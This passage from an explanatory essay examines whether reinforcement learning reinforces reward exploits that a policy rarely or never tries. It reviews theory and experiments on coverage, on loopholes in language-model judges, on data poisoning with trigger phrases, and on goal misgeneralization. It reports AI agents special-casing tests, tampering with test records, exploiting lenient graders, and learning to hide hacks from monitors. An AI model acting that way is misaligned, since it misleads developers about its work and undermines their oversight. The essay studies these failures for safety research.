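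In the example, A passes the test and B fails it when training samples only A. The same reasoning applies to a run of any length. If no episode contains B, the two runs make the same first update, which gives them the same policy and therefore the same next batch of episodes, and so on to the end. This proves the weak version for any algorithm whose updates use only the rewards in its episodes. The proof holds for a neural network of any size, but it doesn't limit how much behavior in B can change.

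The size of that change depends on how similar the two situations are under the policy's parameterization. In the example, the similarity is φ(A)·φ(B) = 0.8. If B's description were (0, 1), the similarity would be zero and the probability of the exploit in B would stay at 0.50, as in a lookup table. If it were (−0.8, 0.6), rewarding the exploit in A would lower its probability in B to 0.31.

Varga and colleagues prove a general version of this for neural networks. When a network learns from a batch of steps, the change in its policy at a situation outside the batch is a sum over those steps. Each term multiplies the reward that followed the step by a measure of similarity between the two situations, called the neural tangent kernel, with a correction for how probable the action was. Two situations are similar if the parameter changes that make an action more probable in one also do so in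 the other. They derive the formula by adding the outside situation to the batch with a reward of zero, which makes its own term drop out. The result is exact for infinitely small updates and approximate for real ones. The formula gives the effect of training on A once the kernel is known, but why a network treats two situations as similar is a separate question about its inductive bias.

They also use the formula in reverse. If a designer knows how the agent should act in some situation, the formula gives the artificial reward that would produce that behavior, and training can include the situation and its reward in the batch as if the agent had been there. Well-chosen additions of this kind sped up learning in simulated pole-balancing and lunar lander tasks. By the counterfactual test this is direct optimization, since a different artificial reward would have led to different parameters,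 but the designer had to supply the missing information by hand.

### Situations that only early episodes reach

Some apparent generalization is direct optimization that is easy to overlook. Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, study a controller that must bring a moving system to rest. The system's state is a list of n numbers, the controller multiplies it by a matrix to get the control signal, and the cost is the sum of the squared states over H steps. Razin and colleagues train from so few starting states that infinitely many controllers achieve the lowest training cost but differ arbitrarily on other starting states.

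Their first result is close to the coverage argument. If the controller starts at zero, then after training it still applies no control in any state at right angles to every state that came up in training. In some systems the states never leave the directions they started in, so policy gradient learns nothing about the other directions.

The second result concerns a system that cycles through all n directions in turn when nothing controls it. Training uses a single starting state, yet the trained controller handles the others almost perfectly. For n = 5 and H = 95, its error on unseen starting states is at most 0.64% of the error of a controller that ignores them. This happens because the untrained controller does nothing, so the system drifts through every direction in the first episode, and the first update uses data from all of them. That update already solves the training task. From then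 on the controller stops the system at once, and no later episode visits the other directions.

The situations a finished policy visits can therefore understate what training covered. A coding agent that now goes straight to the faulty module may have spent its early episodes searching through configuration files and build scripts, and the rewards from those episodes shaped how it handles them. Training can also sample a situation without ever starting an episode there. Razin and colleagues got similar results in experiments with nonlinear systems and neural network controllers, although their proofs are for linear systems.

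Sharing parameters can also worsen behavior in situations that training does visit. In *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, Nota and Thomas (2020) examine the common update that omits the discount on later steps, and prove that it need not be the gradient of any objective. In one of their examples, a single parameter sets the probability p of choosing the first of two actions in every situation, and γ is zero, so each update depends only on the immediate reward. The update raises the parameter by 2p(1 − p) in the first situation and lowers it by 4p(1 − p) in the second, so p falls toward zero. The total reward is 198p − 99, so the policy approaches the worst possible total, −99. It also approaches the worst discounted reward. The correct formula would have given the second situation no weight. Direct optimization, as the counterfactual test defines it, therefore means only that the reward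 influenced the policy, not that the policy became good at earning it.

### When the mathematics allows exploits to spread

Agarwal and colleagues extend their guarantees to policies with shared parameters, and this extension bears directly on the strong version. At each update, the algorithm they study fits a linear formula that predicts the value of each action in the situations the current policy visits. The transfer error is the average squared error that the formula that best fits those situations would make in the situations some comparison policy visits. If this error is small, and training has enough samples and sufficiently varied features, the trained policy will earn almost as much reward as the comparison policy.

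The comparison policy can be any policy, including one that exploits the reward at every opportunity. The coverage condition applies to features rather than individual situations. In the two-weight example, suppose training samples A and a third situation, C, with φ(C) = (0, 1). Together, A and C determine both weights, and therefore the behavior in B, which training never samples. If exploits are rewarded in B according to the same pattern as in A and C, the policy can be close to optimal in B as measured by the proxy.

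This contradicts the strong version as a general claim about policy gradients but is consistent with the weak one. Training doesn't make the transfer error small. Its size depends on how rewards in the unvisited situations relate to those in the visited ones, and if exploits in B carry a penalty, the policy may exploit there anyway and receive less reward. Such theory also tends to be pessimistic. Agarwal and colleagues remark that modern machine learning often transfers to new distributions much better than worst-case bounds suggest.

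### Algorithms with other sources of information

The proof of the weak version assumed that updates use only rewards from the run's own episodes. This holds for the coding agent whose developer compares the reward for each of eight attempts at a bug with their average. Other algorithms also use other information, and how far the argument applies to them depends on what that information is.

Natural policy gradient is the clearest exception in theory. In an ordinary update, a low d(s) slows learning in rare situations. Natural policy gradient rescales the gradient according to how strongly each parameter affects the policy's behavior, averaged over the same visits. For a softmax table, d(s) then cancels, and each entry moves in proportion to its advantage. Agarwal and colleagues prove that this gets within ε of the best reward in at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) updates, with no mismatch coefficient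 in the bound. On the chain with H = 600, where the ordinary gradient is vanishingly small, it needs at most about 720,000 updates to come within 1 point. Stepping forward has an advantage of roughly 400 in the last situation before the reward, so the policy learns to do it there first, and then in earlier situations, working back along the chain.

To do this, the algorithm needs the exact advantage of every action in every situation the agent could reach. Someone with a complete description of the environment could calculate these advantages, but a run that learns from episodes has no estimate for a situation it never entered. Xiao also analyzes a sample-based version of a related method, which relies on a simulator. There the mismatch coefficient appears again, and the bound on the number of samples grows with the cube of that coefficient. Even with exact advantages, the guarantee excludes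 situations that no policy can reach from the training tasks, because d(s) is zero there and cannot be canceled.

Training with a learned value function, often called a critic, can make an action more probable even if the agent has never tried it. A critic is a network that predicts future reward. Developers commonly train it by temporal-difference learning, which adjusts each prediction toward the reward just received plus the prediction for the next situation. The critic also shares parameters between situations, so it produces a prediction for every situation and action, including those that never occurred. Some algorithms use these predictions to score all the actions available in a visited situation, not just the one the agent took, and they can make an untried action more probable if its predicted reward is high. If the critic has learned that tampering with checks tends to earn reward,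 it may also predict high reward for a form of tampering that appears in no episode.

The critic still learns from rewards that the agent received elsewhere, so the true reward in the unvisited situation has no influence on its prediction. That prediction is accurate to the extent that the new situation resembles the old ones in relevant ways. The policy can therefore be optimized for a predicted reward in B even though B fails the counterfactual test. Kernel methods can describe this process too. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (St-Arnaud, 2026) derives a formula for how the predictions of a very large value network change under temporal-difference training. It then uses the formula, along with known constraints on the environment, to guide exploration in a small grid world, where the agent learned from fewer samples. Predictions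 used this way lead the agent into new situations, whose real rewards then enter training.

A world model predicts what situation will follow each action, so developers can use it to generate imagined episodes and train the policy on them. For this training to be useful, the model has to predict the consequences of actions well enough, and something has to score the results. If a learned reward predictor does the scoring, the situation is the same as with a critic. But developers can also run their actual scoring code on the imagined episodes. If that code contains the million-point rule for writing "passed", and the world model generates a customer's database with a status table, the policy can earn the points there, and training will reinforce the trick. Removing the rule would lead to different parameters, so this is direct optimization of behavior in a situation that no real episode contained.

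## Can training reinforce an exploit that the policy never tries?

Training can sample a situation many times without ever sampling a particular action in it. For example, the coding agent attempted the is_prime task 1,000 times and never redefined "equal".

Reinforcement learning for language models is mostly on-policy, which means each update uses attempts by the current version of the model. If all eight of the model's attempts at a bug fail, each earns a reward of 0, which is also the average, so the update for that bug is zero, even if an approach it didn't try would have passed.

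An untried action can still become more probable. The probabilities of all actions add up to 1, so when an update makes a failed action less probable, the other actions gain the probability it loses. Rewarding one exploit may also make a similar one more likely, because the model uses the same parameters for both. Neither effect depends on the reward the untried action would earn, but either can raise its probability until the policy tries it. After that, its reward affects training. So training can't reinforce an exploit as long as the policy doesn't try it at any point in the run.

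### A sentence the model hardly ever writes

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested how much the starting probability matters by changing it directly. Their target was an exact sentence, the film quotation about life being like a box of chocolates. They made two extra versions of each of four Qwen models from Alibaba. They fine-tuned the "raised" version on film quotations, a fifth of which were the target, and trained the "suppressed" version not to write the target.

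They then ran reinforcement learning with a sparse reward, which is given only for complete success. An output scored 0 unless it contained the exact quotation, in which case it scored 1, minus up to 0.5 for extra words. The table shows the share of outputs that contained the quotation before and after training.

| Model | Raised | Unmodified | Suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
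| Qwen2-7B | 28.8% → 99.6% | 3.5% → 99.9% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.0% → 98.7% | 0.5% → 10.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8.0% → 92.5% | 0.3% → 0.7% | 0% → 0% |

Every model that started at 0% ended at 0%, including the unmodified Qwen3-8B, the largest of the four. Here 0% means no hits in 10,000 samples, so the true rate could still be up to about 0.03%.

The unmodified Qwen2-7B made no visible progress for about 40 steps and then improved rapidly, as one would expect if each chance success makes the next more likely. The two smallest models wrote the quotation about once in 200 and once in 320 attempts, so they probably had some successes to learn from, yet they learned much less. Clay and colleagues describe the Qwen3-1.7B run as a complete failure, although their figures show a twentyfold increase. A longer run might have produced a larger one.

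### Reward for getting closer

In the same paper, Clay and colleagues qualify this result by testing a dense reward, which also gives credit for partial success. For the quotation, they scored an output higher the fewer single-character edits it needed to match the target. With this reward, Qwen3-1.7B went from 0.5% to 48.8%, compared with 10% under the sparse reward. However, the raised version of the same model matched the quotation exactly less often with the dense reward than with the sparse one, probably because a close copy received almost as much reward as an exact one.

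The effect was larger on a competition problem about counting the pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct found the correct answer, 117, in 3.9% of attempts before training, 10.2% after training with a sparse reward, and 92.2% after training with a dense one. For the dense reward, a larger language model checked each attempt for five milestones, such as setting up the factorization and applying the limits on x and y. Later milestones were worth more, so that the model wouldn't stop at the easy early steps. All five together were worth 0.6, and the correct answer was worth 1.

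Clay and colleagues conclude that a dense and accurate reward can teach behavior that the base model, the model before reinforcement learning, almost never produces. Their results support a narrower claim, because dense reward made rare behavior common but didn't raise the rate in any model that started at zero. The unmodified Qwen3-8B still never wrote the quotation, and the suppressed version of the mathematics model still never answered 117. The starting rate also doesn't fully determine the outcome, since sparse reward took Qwen2-7B from 3.5% to 99.9% on the quotation but stalled from a similar starting rate on the mathematics problem.

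The suppressed mathematics model's average reward rose to about 0.6, the most it could get without the right answer. Clay and colleagues think it relearned the intermediate steps. But it may simply have learned to answer 118, the result of counting the pair (0, 0) twice. The scoring rule gave that answer 0.6 regardless of the reasoning.

Partial credit therefore matters for proxy exploits because it gives training something to reinforce long before the agent has a complete solution and creates more ways to score without one. The team anticipated that a model might score in one of these ways, by repeating early steps that earn credit, and deducted 0.3 for going in circles.

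### What the theorems assume

Theorists have tried to say exactly how much depends on the base model. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use "coverage" for the probability that a pretrained model gives to good responses. Let π be a policy that does some task well and π̂ the pretrained model. Their coverage profile is

Cov_N = P[ π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N ]

where x is a prompt and y is a response drawn from π. This is the share of π's responses that the pretrained model is at least N times less likely to give, so lower is better. They prove that a low value is necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N to work, a method that samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. For reinforcement learning they have no such theorem, and report only that researchers think some form of coverage is necessary.

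Chen and colleagues also prove that learning to predict the next word tends to produce good coverage of the training text, assuming that some setting of the model's parameters matches the distribution of that text exactly. To apply the result to a task, they also assume that the text includes good responses to it. The same reasoning suggests that if the pretraining text includes enough examples of tampering with tests, the model will start reinforcement learning with some probability of doing it.

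In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) prove results about reinforcement learning itself, but for a much simpler model. Training adjusts only the last layer. Each prompt has exactly one correct response, which is N tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and each token has k possible values. They also assume that some setting of the weights favors every correct token by a clear margin.

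If the base model gives the correct response probability α, the number of times training must check a reward grows in proportion to 1/α. When the base model does no better than guessing, α is 1/k^N, where k is the number of possible tokens and N is the length of the response. With 10 possible tokens and a response of 20 tokens, that is one in 10^20. In the worst case, provably no algorithm that uses only the final reward can avoid this exponential growth in N. With a process reward, which shows after each token whether the response is still correct, the number of checks instead grows with N × k, which is 200 in the example.

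This barrier is high for a long exploit that has to be exactly right, such as seizing control of the reward signal through dozens of unfamiliar steps. It is much lower for a short exploit, or for one that works in many variants, as special-casing usually does. When many variants work, the theorem's assumption of a single correct response doesn't hold.

*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) analyzes an idealized update for a single question with a reward of 0 or 1. The update chooses the distribution over responses that is closest to the base model's while reaching a given average reward. This multiplies the probability of every rewarded response by the same factor. A response with probability zero stays at zero, and the proportions among rewarded responses don't change.

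Suppose the coding agent honestly fixes a certain bug in 20% of attempts, special-cases the tests in 1%, and fails in the rest. If an update raises the pass rate from 21% to 84% and keeps the 20 to 1 ratio, honest fixes rise to 80% and special-casing to 4%. If the agent can't fix a bug and passes only by special-casing the tests in 1% of attempts, an update that raises the pass rate to 84% makes it special-case the tests in 84% of attempts. In this idealized picture, exploits become the dominant behavior on tasks where honest work fails, and they can spread to other tasks only because the model shares parameters between tasks.

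### Can training go beyond the base model?

The idealized update never makes a question harder to solve, but real training does. A model's softmax gives every possible response some probability, so Wu and colleagues count a question as solvable by a model if at least one of a fixed number of attempts, often several thousand, succeeds. By this measure, ProRL-1.5B-v2, a heavily trained model, could solve 48 questions that its base model could not, but could no longer solve 175 that the base model could. Training mostly made existing successes more reliable. On a graph-coloring task, it raised an earlier version's single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but both that version and the base model solved every question when given 2,048 attempts at each.

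In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) trace such losses to interference between problems. Most of the rewards often come from problems the model already solves, and learning from them can make correct solutions to harder problems less likely. Once the model stops producing those solutions, training has no examples of them to reinforce. In one experiment, the trained model fell behind its base model after about 300 training steps when each had 256 attempts per problem.

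Other experiments suggest the opposite, especially for agents that act over many steps. *KARL* (2026) trained agents from GLM 4.5 Air, and after three rounds of training they did better with two attempts than the original model did with sixteen. They also solved some problems that the original had failed in all sixteen attempts. But sixteen failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 17%, so the original may already have been able to produce these solutions occasionally. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that trained agents stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew, across several training algorithms and model architectures.

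Compounding may explain part of this. An agent that gets each of ten steps right half the time completes all ten about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it completes all ten 35% of the time, even though no single step is new. The same arithmetic applies to a ten-step exploit if the agent practices those steps in ordinary work.

The training procedure also matters. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a partly pretrained model and improved its results on school mathematics both with one attempt and with 32. When supervised fine-tuning came first, reinforcement learning mainly made solutions the model could already produce more likely. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) ordered problems according to the model's current limits, which often improved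 results with both few and many attempts.

Developers can also reward novelty. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) added a bonus for responses whose internal representations differ from those of other attempts at the same prompt. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the resulting model did as well with 80 attempts as a conventionally trained one with 256.

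All of this work aims to get models to try things they wouldn't otherwise try. An exploit that the policy has never tried goes unreinforced only as long as these methods don't lead the policy to try it, and a novelty bonus doesn't distinguish a new proof from a new way to fool the grader.

### Which loopholes does a run find?

Mallen suggested that many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without certain hacks that training would have favored, because they never tried them. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested this idea on real loopholes in language-model judges, which developers often use to compare answers with a reference solution. Some judges accept absurd answers, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". The team trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems with such judges as the only source of reward, and tracked 14 kinds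 of absurd answer.

The model almost never produced an exploit on its own. Before training, only 19 of 174,760 responses fell into any of the 14 kinds. In a run against a judge with known flaws, the unmodified model produced 5 exploits in 76,800 attempts, and none became common, even though the loopholes were available throughout.

The team then fine-tuned the model to give each kind of absurd answer occasionally, in 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the fine-tuning examples. For each kind they calculated its exposure, the number of rewarded examples to expect per training step:

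exposure = attempts per step × probability of producing it × probability that the judge accepts it

An exploit took off in 12 runs, and the first to take off was always the one with the highest exposure. The answer the judge accepted most readily took off first in only 6 of them, and the answer the model gave most often did so in only 2. The first exploit typically took off after the model had collected a few hundred rewarded examples of it, so halving the exposure roughly doubled the time this took.

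These exploits became common only on hard problems, as the idealized update would suggest. The training method compares eight attempts at the same problem and scales each reward by the spread within the group. If the judge accepts one attempt in eight, that attempt gets a weight of about 2.5. If it accepts six, each gets about 0.5. A successful exploit therefore affects the update much more when the other attempts fail.

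These runs lasted only 300 steps. Anthropic summarized 1.5 million episodes from the last stage of training Claude Opus 5. At the untouched model's rate, a run with that many episodes would contain about 100 absurd answers. Whether training would reinforce answers this rare is an open question. Larger models may also start with very different rates, particularly for exploits that people discuss online.

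### When an exploit comes within reach

The training distribution depends on the policy, so it changes as the policy changes. An exploit absent from the first 10,000 episodes may appear later because the agent has become more skilled or has learned a simpler exploit that leads to it.

Suppose a full exploit needs three unusual steps, and the agent takes each with probability 1% when it gets the chance. If only the complete exploit earns reward, the agent will find it about once in a million attempts. But if each step earns some extra reward, the agent will find the first within about 100 attempts, and training can make it routine. The agent can then learn the second and third steps the same way, finding each within another 100 attempts or so. A reward for the fraction of tests passed could work this way. The agent might first hard-code the answer to one difficult test, then to several, and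 eventually write code that looks up the expected outputs in the test file. By then, training is directly optimizing an exploit that the original policy had almost no chance of producing.

Lyu and colleagues saw a related succession in four runs that they seeded with two exploits, a common one and a rarer one that the judge accepted more often. The common one always took off first. In three of the runs, the rarer one took off 10 to 130 steps later and had replaced it by the end, even though its initial exposure was lower than that of any exploit that took off in the main experiment. Training reinforces an attempt only if its reward is above its group's average. Early on, the average was low, and the common exploit gained most because it appeared most. Once that exploit filled most of the group, the average rose to its acceptance rate, and only something the judge accepted more often could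 still gain.

In the fourth run, the model stopped producing the rarer exploit before training could reinforce it, so it kept using the first one. Another run with the same two exploits and the same judge had the opposite outcome. Results like this are path-dependent, meaning what training finally reinforces depends on which behaviors happened to come up earlier, and in what order.

Penalties can have the same effect. Mallen describes an agent that tries a certain hack early in training, gets caught a few times, and never tries it again, although a subtler version would have earned more reward. Suppose the agent tampers with tests in 1% of attempts, always clumsily, and each penalty halves the chance that it tampers in any way. After 20 penalties, the rate is about one in 100 million. Another million attempts would probably contain no tampering, so training would never reinforce a careful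 version, even though one would work.

That outcome depends on the penalty for clumsy tampering also discouraging careful tampering. If the agent instead learns to avoid only what the monitor catches, the penalty pushes it toward careful tampering. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) cites evidence that training against a monitor can teach models to hide their hacking. Early penalties therefore offer the most plausible protection when the monitor catches nearly every variant the agent is likely to try.

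A policy can lose useful behavior in the same way. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, trained a medical language model on simulated patients to choose which questions to ask before deciding on treatment. When only the final decision was rewarded, the model often learned to ask one question and then decide, which worked for common cases but could fail in rare emergencies. When they gave the model examples that lacked the right action for a rare, dangerous case, later reinforcement learning didn't reliably restore that action, even though the model could still have sampled it. This failure fits the pattern in Clay and colleagues' smallest models, and suggests that a possible action may still be too rare for training to pick up. The simulated cases were simple, however, and the test set for diagnosis included only two high-risk patients,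 so the rates mean little.

To measure how much the course of a run affects hacking, Deng and colleagues carried out 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes and recorded the first step at which at least half of the attempts were hacks. A model that hacked more before training didn't always reach that point sooner. Runs from the same starting model diverged when the team changed the learning rate, the number of attempts per problem or the order of the problems, and even identical set-ups gave different results by chance. This is compatible with the exposure result, because that result predicts which of several exploits will come first within a run, while these experiments tested whether the starting rate predicts timing across runs.

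Hacking began sooner when the model had more attempts per problem, as one would expect if hacking is limited by how often the model happens to find the loophole. Moving from easy problems to hard ones also made hacking worse. The team then fitted a simulator to a few small runs and used it to search for a better order. Training on the same problems in the new order ran almost twice as long before hacking became dominant.

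## How rare can a situation be before training stops shaping behavior in it?

The weak version of the coverage argument applies to situations that no episode contains. It nearly applies to situations that are very rare in training. A run may never sample such a situation, or it may sample it a few times without the rewards there changing what the policy does. The chance that a run misses it is easy to calculate. Whether a few encounters are enough to change the policy's behavior depends on what it learns from the rest of its training.

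### What a finite sample misses

If an event has probability p in each episode, the chance that n independent episodes include it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose one project in a million gives the coding agent write access to the file that records its test results. A training run of 100,000 episodes then has about a 9.5% chance of including such a project. In the other roughly 90% of runs, the reward for tampering with that file can't influence the resulting agent. If customers later use the agent a billion times, they will give it about 1,000 such projects. Even a run of 1.5 million episodes, as many as Anthropic summarized for Claude Opus 5, would include 1.5 such projects on average and has a 22% chance of including none.

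Testing a finished agent has the same limit. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that evaluations typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. If n tests produce no failures, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/n, by a common rule of thumb. So 100,000 tests without a failure are compatible with 30 failures per million uses, or 30,000 per billion.

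The rule comes from finding the failure rate p at which there is still a 5% chance of seeing no failures in n tests, which means solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* gives the exact solution, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 1,000 tests that is 0.2991%, very close to the rule's approximation of 0.3%.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and come from the same distribution as later use. It also assumes a fixed policy, so a period of training without failures can't be counted as evidence. Finally, it assumes that the tests would have revealed a failure. Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that no patient in a trial reported, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends first asking how thoroughly the trial looked for them. This last assumption is the weakest for a coding agent,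 because an agent that special-cases the tests will have a perfect record if the test suite is the only check.

Jones and colleagues learned more from the same number of queries by measuring the probability that each would produce a harmful answer, rather than recording only whether it did. Many queries that a model nearly always refuses still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities for n queries, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which is the earlier formula with unequal probabilities. The highest probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows, so the team could extrapolate from the ten highest in a small test. For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of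 the true value. The method still assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones.

### How many encounters are enough?

A tiny share of the training data can be enough to shape behavior. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on ordinary text plus a few documents of their own, each made up of normal text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. With 250 of these documents, models of every size they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and to write normally otherwise. 100 documents were not enough to teach this behavior.

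The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. That model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, yet poisoning it took no more documents. The effect depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. The same pattern appeared when the team fine-tuned finished models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger.

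This finding has limits. In a related experiment that taught a model to switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly eroded the effect. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds that sensitivity to such data depends on the model's size and how far training has progressed, so 250 isn't a universal threshold.

The task was also easy to learn from few examples. Each poisoned document contained the response the model was supposed to learn, whereas a reward only scores what the policy did. The trigger appeared nowhere else in the data, so the model never saw it followed by a different response. The German-switching models even learned to ignore phrases that resembled the trigger.

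A rare situation in reinforcement learning often lacks both advantages. Suppose 1 project in 100 has a faulty test that rejects the correct fix. The project looks like the other 99, where the agent has learned to do whatever makes the tests pass. To change that habit, the rewards from the rare projects have to outweigh what the agent learns from all the others or add an exception to it.

### A near-optimal policy with the wrong goal

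Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove a theorem about this problem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). They assume that the training reward correctly measures the intended goal. For the coding agent, suppose the developer pays expert reviewers to score every fix, and the proxy goal is to make the visible tests pass. All scores lie between 0 and 1.

In most tasks the tests are sound, and any policy that is best at passing them is also best at fixing the bug. The remaining tasks are distinguishing situations, in each of which some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal scores more than C below the best possible score on the intended goal. Let α be the share of distinguishing situations in training and β their share in deployment, with β larger than α. Let ε be the optimization tolerance, which is how far the trained policy's average score may fall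 below the best possible average. It reflects everything that keeps training from being perfect, such as noise and limited time, and nobody sets it directly.

According to their Theorem 1, if α is no greater than ε, there is a policy that

- comes within ε of the best possible average score in training,
- pursues the proxy goal optimally in deployment, and
- falls more than βC short of the best possible average score on the intended goal in deployment.

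The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy goal in every task. In training, this policy loses nothing on ordinary tasks and at most 1 point on each distinguishing task, so its average loss is at most α, which is within the tolerance. In deployment, a share β of the tasks are distinguishing, and the policy loses more than C on each.

With α = 1%, ε = 2%, β = 1 and C = 0.8, the test-passing agent loses at most 0.01 in training, so it counts as near-optimal. If a company then uses it to maintain old software in which every project has outdated tests, it scores more than 0.8 below an agent that fixes the bugs.

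Training would exclude this agent if the tolerance stayed the same but there were more distinguishing tasks. The agent loses more than 0.8 in each such task, so its average loss exceeds 0.02 once they make up 2.5% of training. More thorough optimization also helps, because a smaller ε lowers the average loss that training tolerates. But if α is zero, as in the weak version of the coverage argument, the proxy-pursuing policy loses nothing in training, and the theorem applies even to a perfect optimizer.

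The theorem shows only that such a policy can exist within the tolerance, not that training is likely to find it. The tolerance also allows the policy that fixes bugs honestly and one that acts at random whenever a test is faulty. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say explicitly that they do not model which of these policies a network tends to learn, which depends on its inductive bias.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that the size of a loss in deployment, measured from the best possible result, doesn't separate a mediocre outcome from a disaster. They compare the result with what would have happened if nobody had deployed the agent. Suppose the best possible score is 1 and the agent achieves 0.15. If the company's software would have scored 0.1 without the agent, the agent has helped a little. If the software would have scored 0.9,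 the agent has done serious damage. To measure how catastrophic the damage is, they add a second reference point, the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. The closer the result comes to that value, the more of what people had built the agent has undone.

A developer can try to offset the rarity of a disaster with a heavy penalty. If the penalty for a failure that occurs in 1% of tasks is 50 points rather than 1, the failure lowers the average score by 0.5, and a policy that ignores the failure is no longer near-optimal. But a run of 100,000 episodes has a 90% chance of never sampling the one-in-a-million project, and so never applying the penalty, whatever its size.

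### Coins and cheese

Experiments with video games show that agents learn the wrong goal when training rarely includes situations that distinguish it from the right one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) provided the first demonstrations. In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left end of a level and earns 10 points for reaching a coin, avoiding enemies and obstacles on the way. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't memorize a route. During training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers then moved it to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles.

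They next trained a series of agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was moved. Moving it in 2% of levels was enough to greatly reduce the failure, and moving it more often helped further. For comparison, they calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it. Even the agents that had never trained with a moved coin missed it less often than that, so these agents hadn't learned to ignore the coin completely.

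How far the coin moves may matter as well as how often. The same team trained a mouse to find cheese in a maze, placing the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner. As they enlarged the region, the mouse got better at finding cheese elsewhere in the maze, but it kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, probably because heading for the corner loses little reward when the cheese is always near it. In the terms of Theorem 1, these levels have a small C.

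The CoinRun results leave open what happens below 2%. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three kinds of maze, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. They also ran training with no distinguishing levels and with only distinguishing levels. Their ordinary training method, domain randomization, draws levels from a fixed distribution and rewards the intended goal in all of them.

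| Maze | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels | Share at which ordinary training succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese away from the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish in different places | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10 keys and 3 chests, not 3 keys and 10 chests | About 10% |

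Below these shares, the agents still did well on the ordinary levels but competently pursued the proxy goal on the distinguishing ones. In Keys and Chests, for example, they kept gathering keys when there were no longer enough chests to use them on.

A run on Cheese in the Corner lasted 200 million moves and drew about 1.6 million levels, so even a 1% share of distinguishing levels still gave these agents roughly 16,000 with the cheese away from the corner. That was not enough, though 250 documents were enough to teach a language model to respond to a trigger. The two experiments differ in many ways, but the contrast fits the idea that rare situations have little influence when the rest of training rewards a conflicting habit.

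Longer training helped somewhat. In Cheese on a Dish, when only 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, which had been too few, agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing as training continued past 200 million moves. With still smaller shares, even 1.5 billion moves brought little improvement. This is roughly what one would expect from Theorem 1 if longer training slowly reduces ε.

The thresholds also depend on details unrelated to rarity. In Cheese on a Dish, the mouse's input normally encoded the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once. When the team encoded each position once, ordinary training became fairly robust even with few distinguishing levels. The 1%, 2% and 10% thresholds therefore apply to particular games and networks, and a developer couldn't use them to work out how many projects with faulty tests a coding agent needs.

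The lesson from CoinRun seems to be that developers should vary whatever might separate the intended goal from a proxy. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, confirmed that training with a wider range of coin positions prevents the failure, but warned that developers have to know what to vary. They imagine an assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic to schedule a user's meetings. Booking restaurants always pleases the user during training, so the assistant may learn to book restaurants rather than arrange the meeting the user wants. When the pandemic comes, it keeps recommending restaurants and argues against video calls. None of its training conversations took place during a pandemic, and the developers would have had no particular reason to invent one that did.

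### Training on the worst cases

An algorithm can search for situations that developers haven't thought of. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study a method in which an adversary chooses training levels where the policy has high regret, which is the difference between the best possible score on a level and the policy's own score. If the mouse always runs to the corner, its regret is zero when the cheese is there and high when the cheese is elsewhere. The adversary therefore supplies more levels with the cheese elsewhere until the mouse learns to look for it. The method is called minimax regret because it trains the policy to minimize the maximum regret that the adversary can produce.

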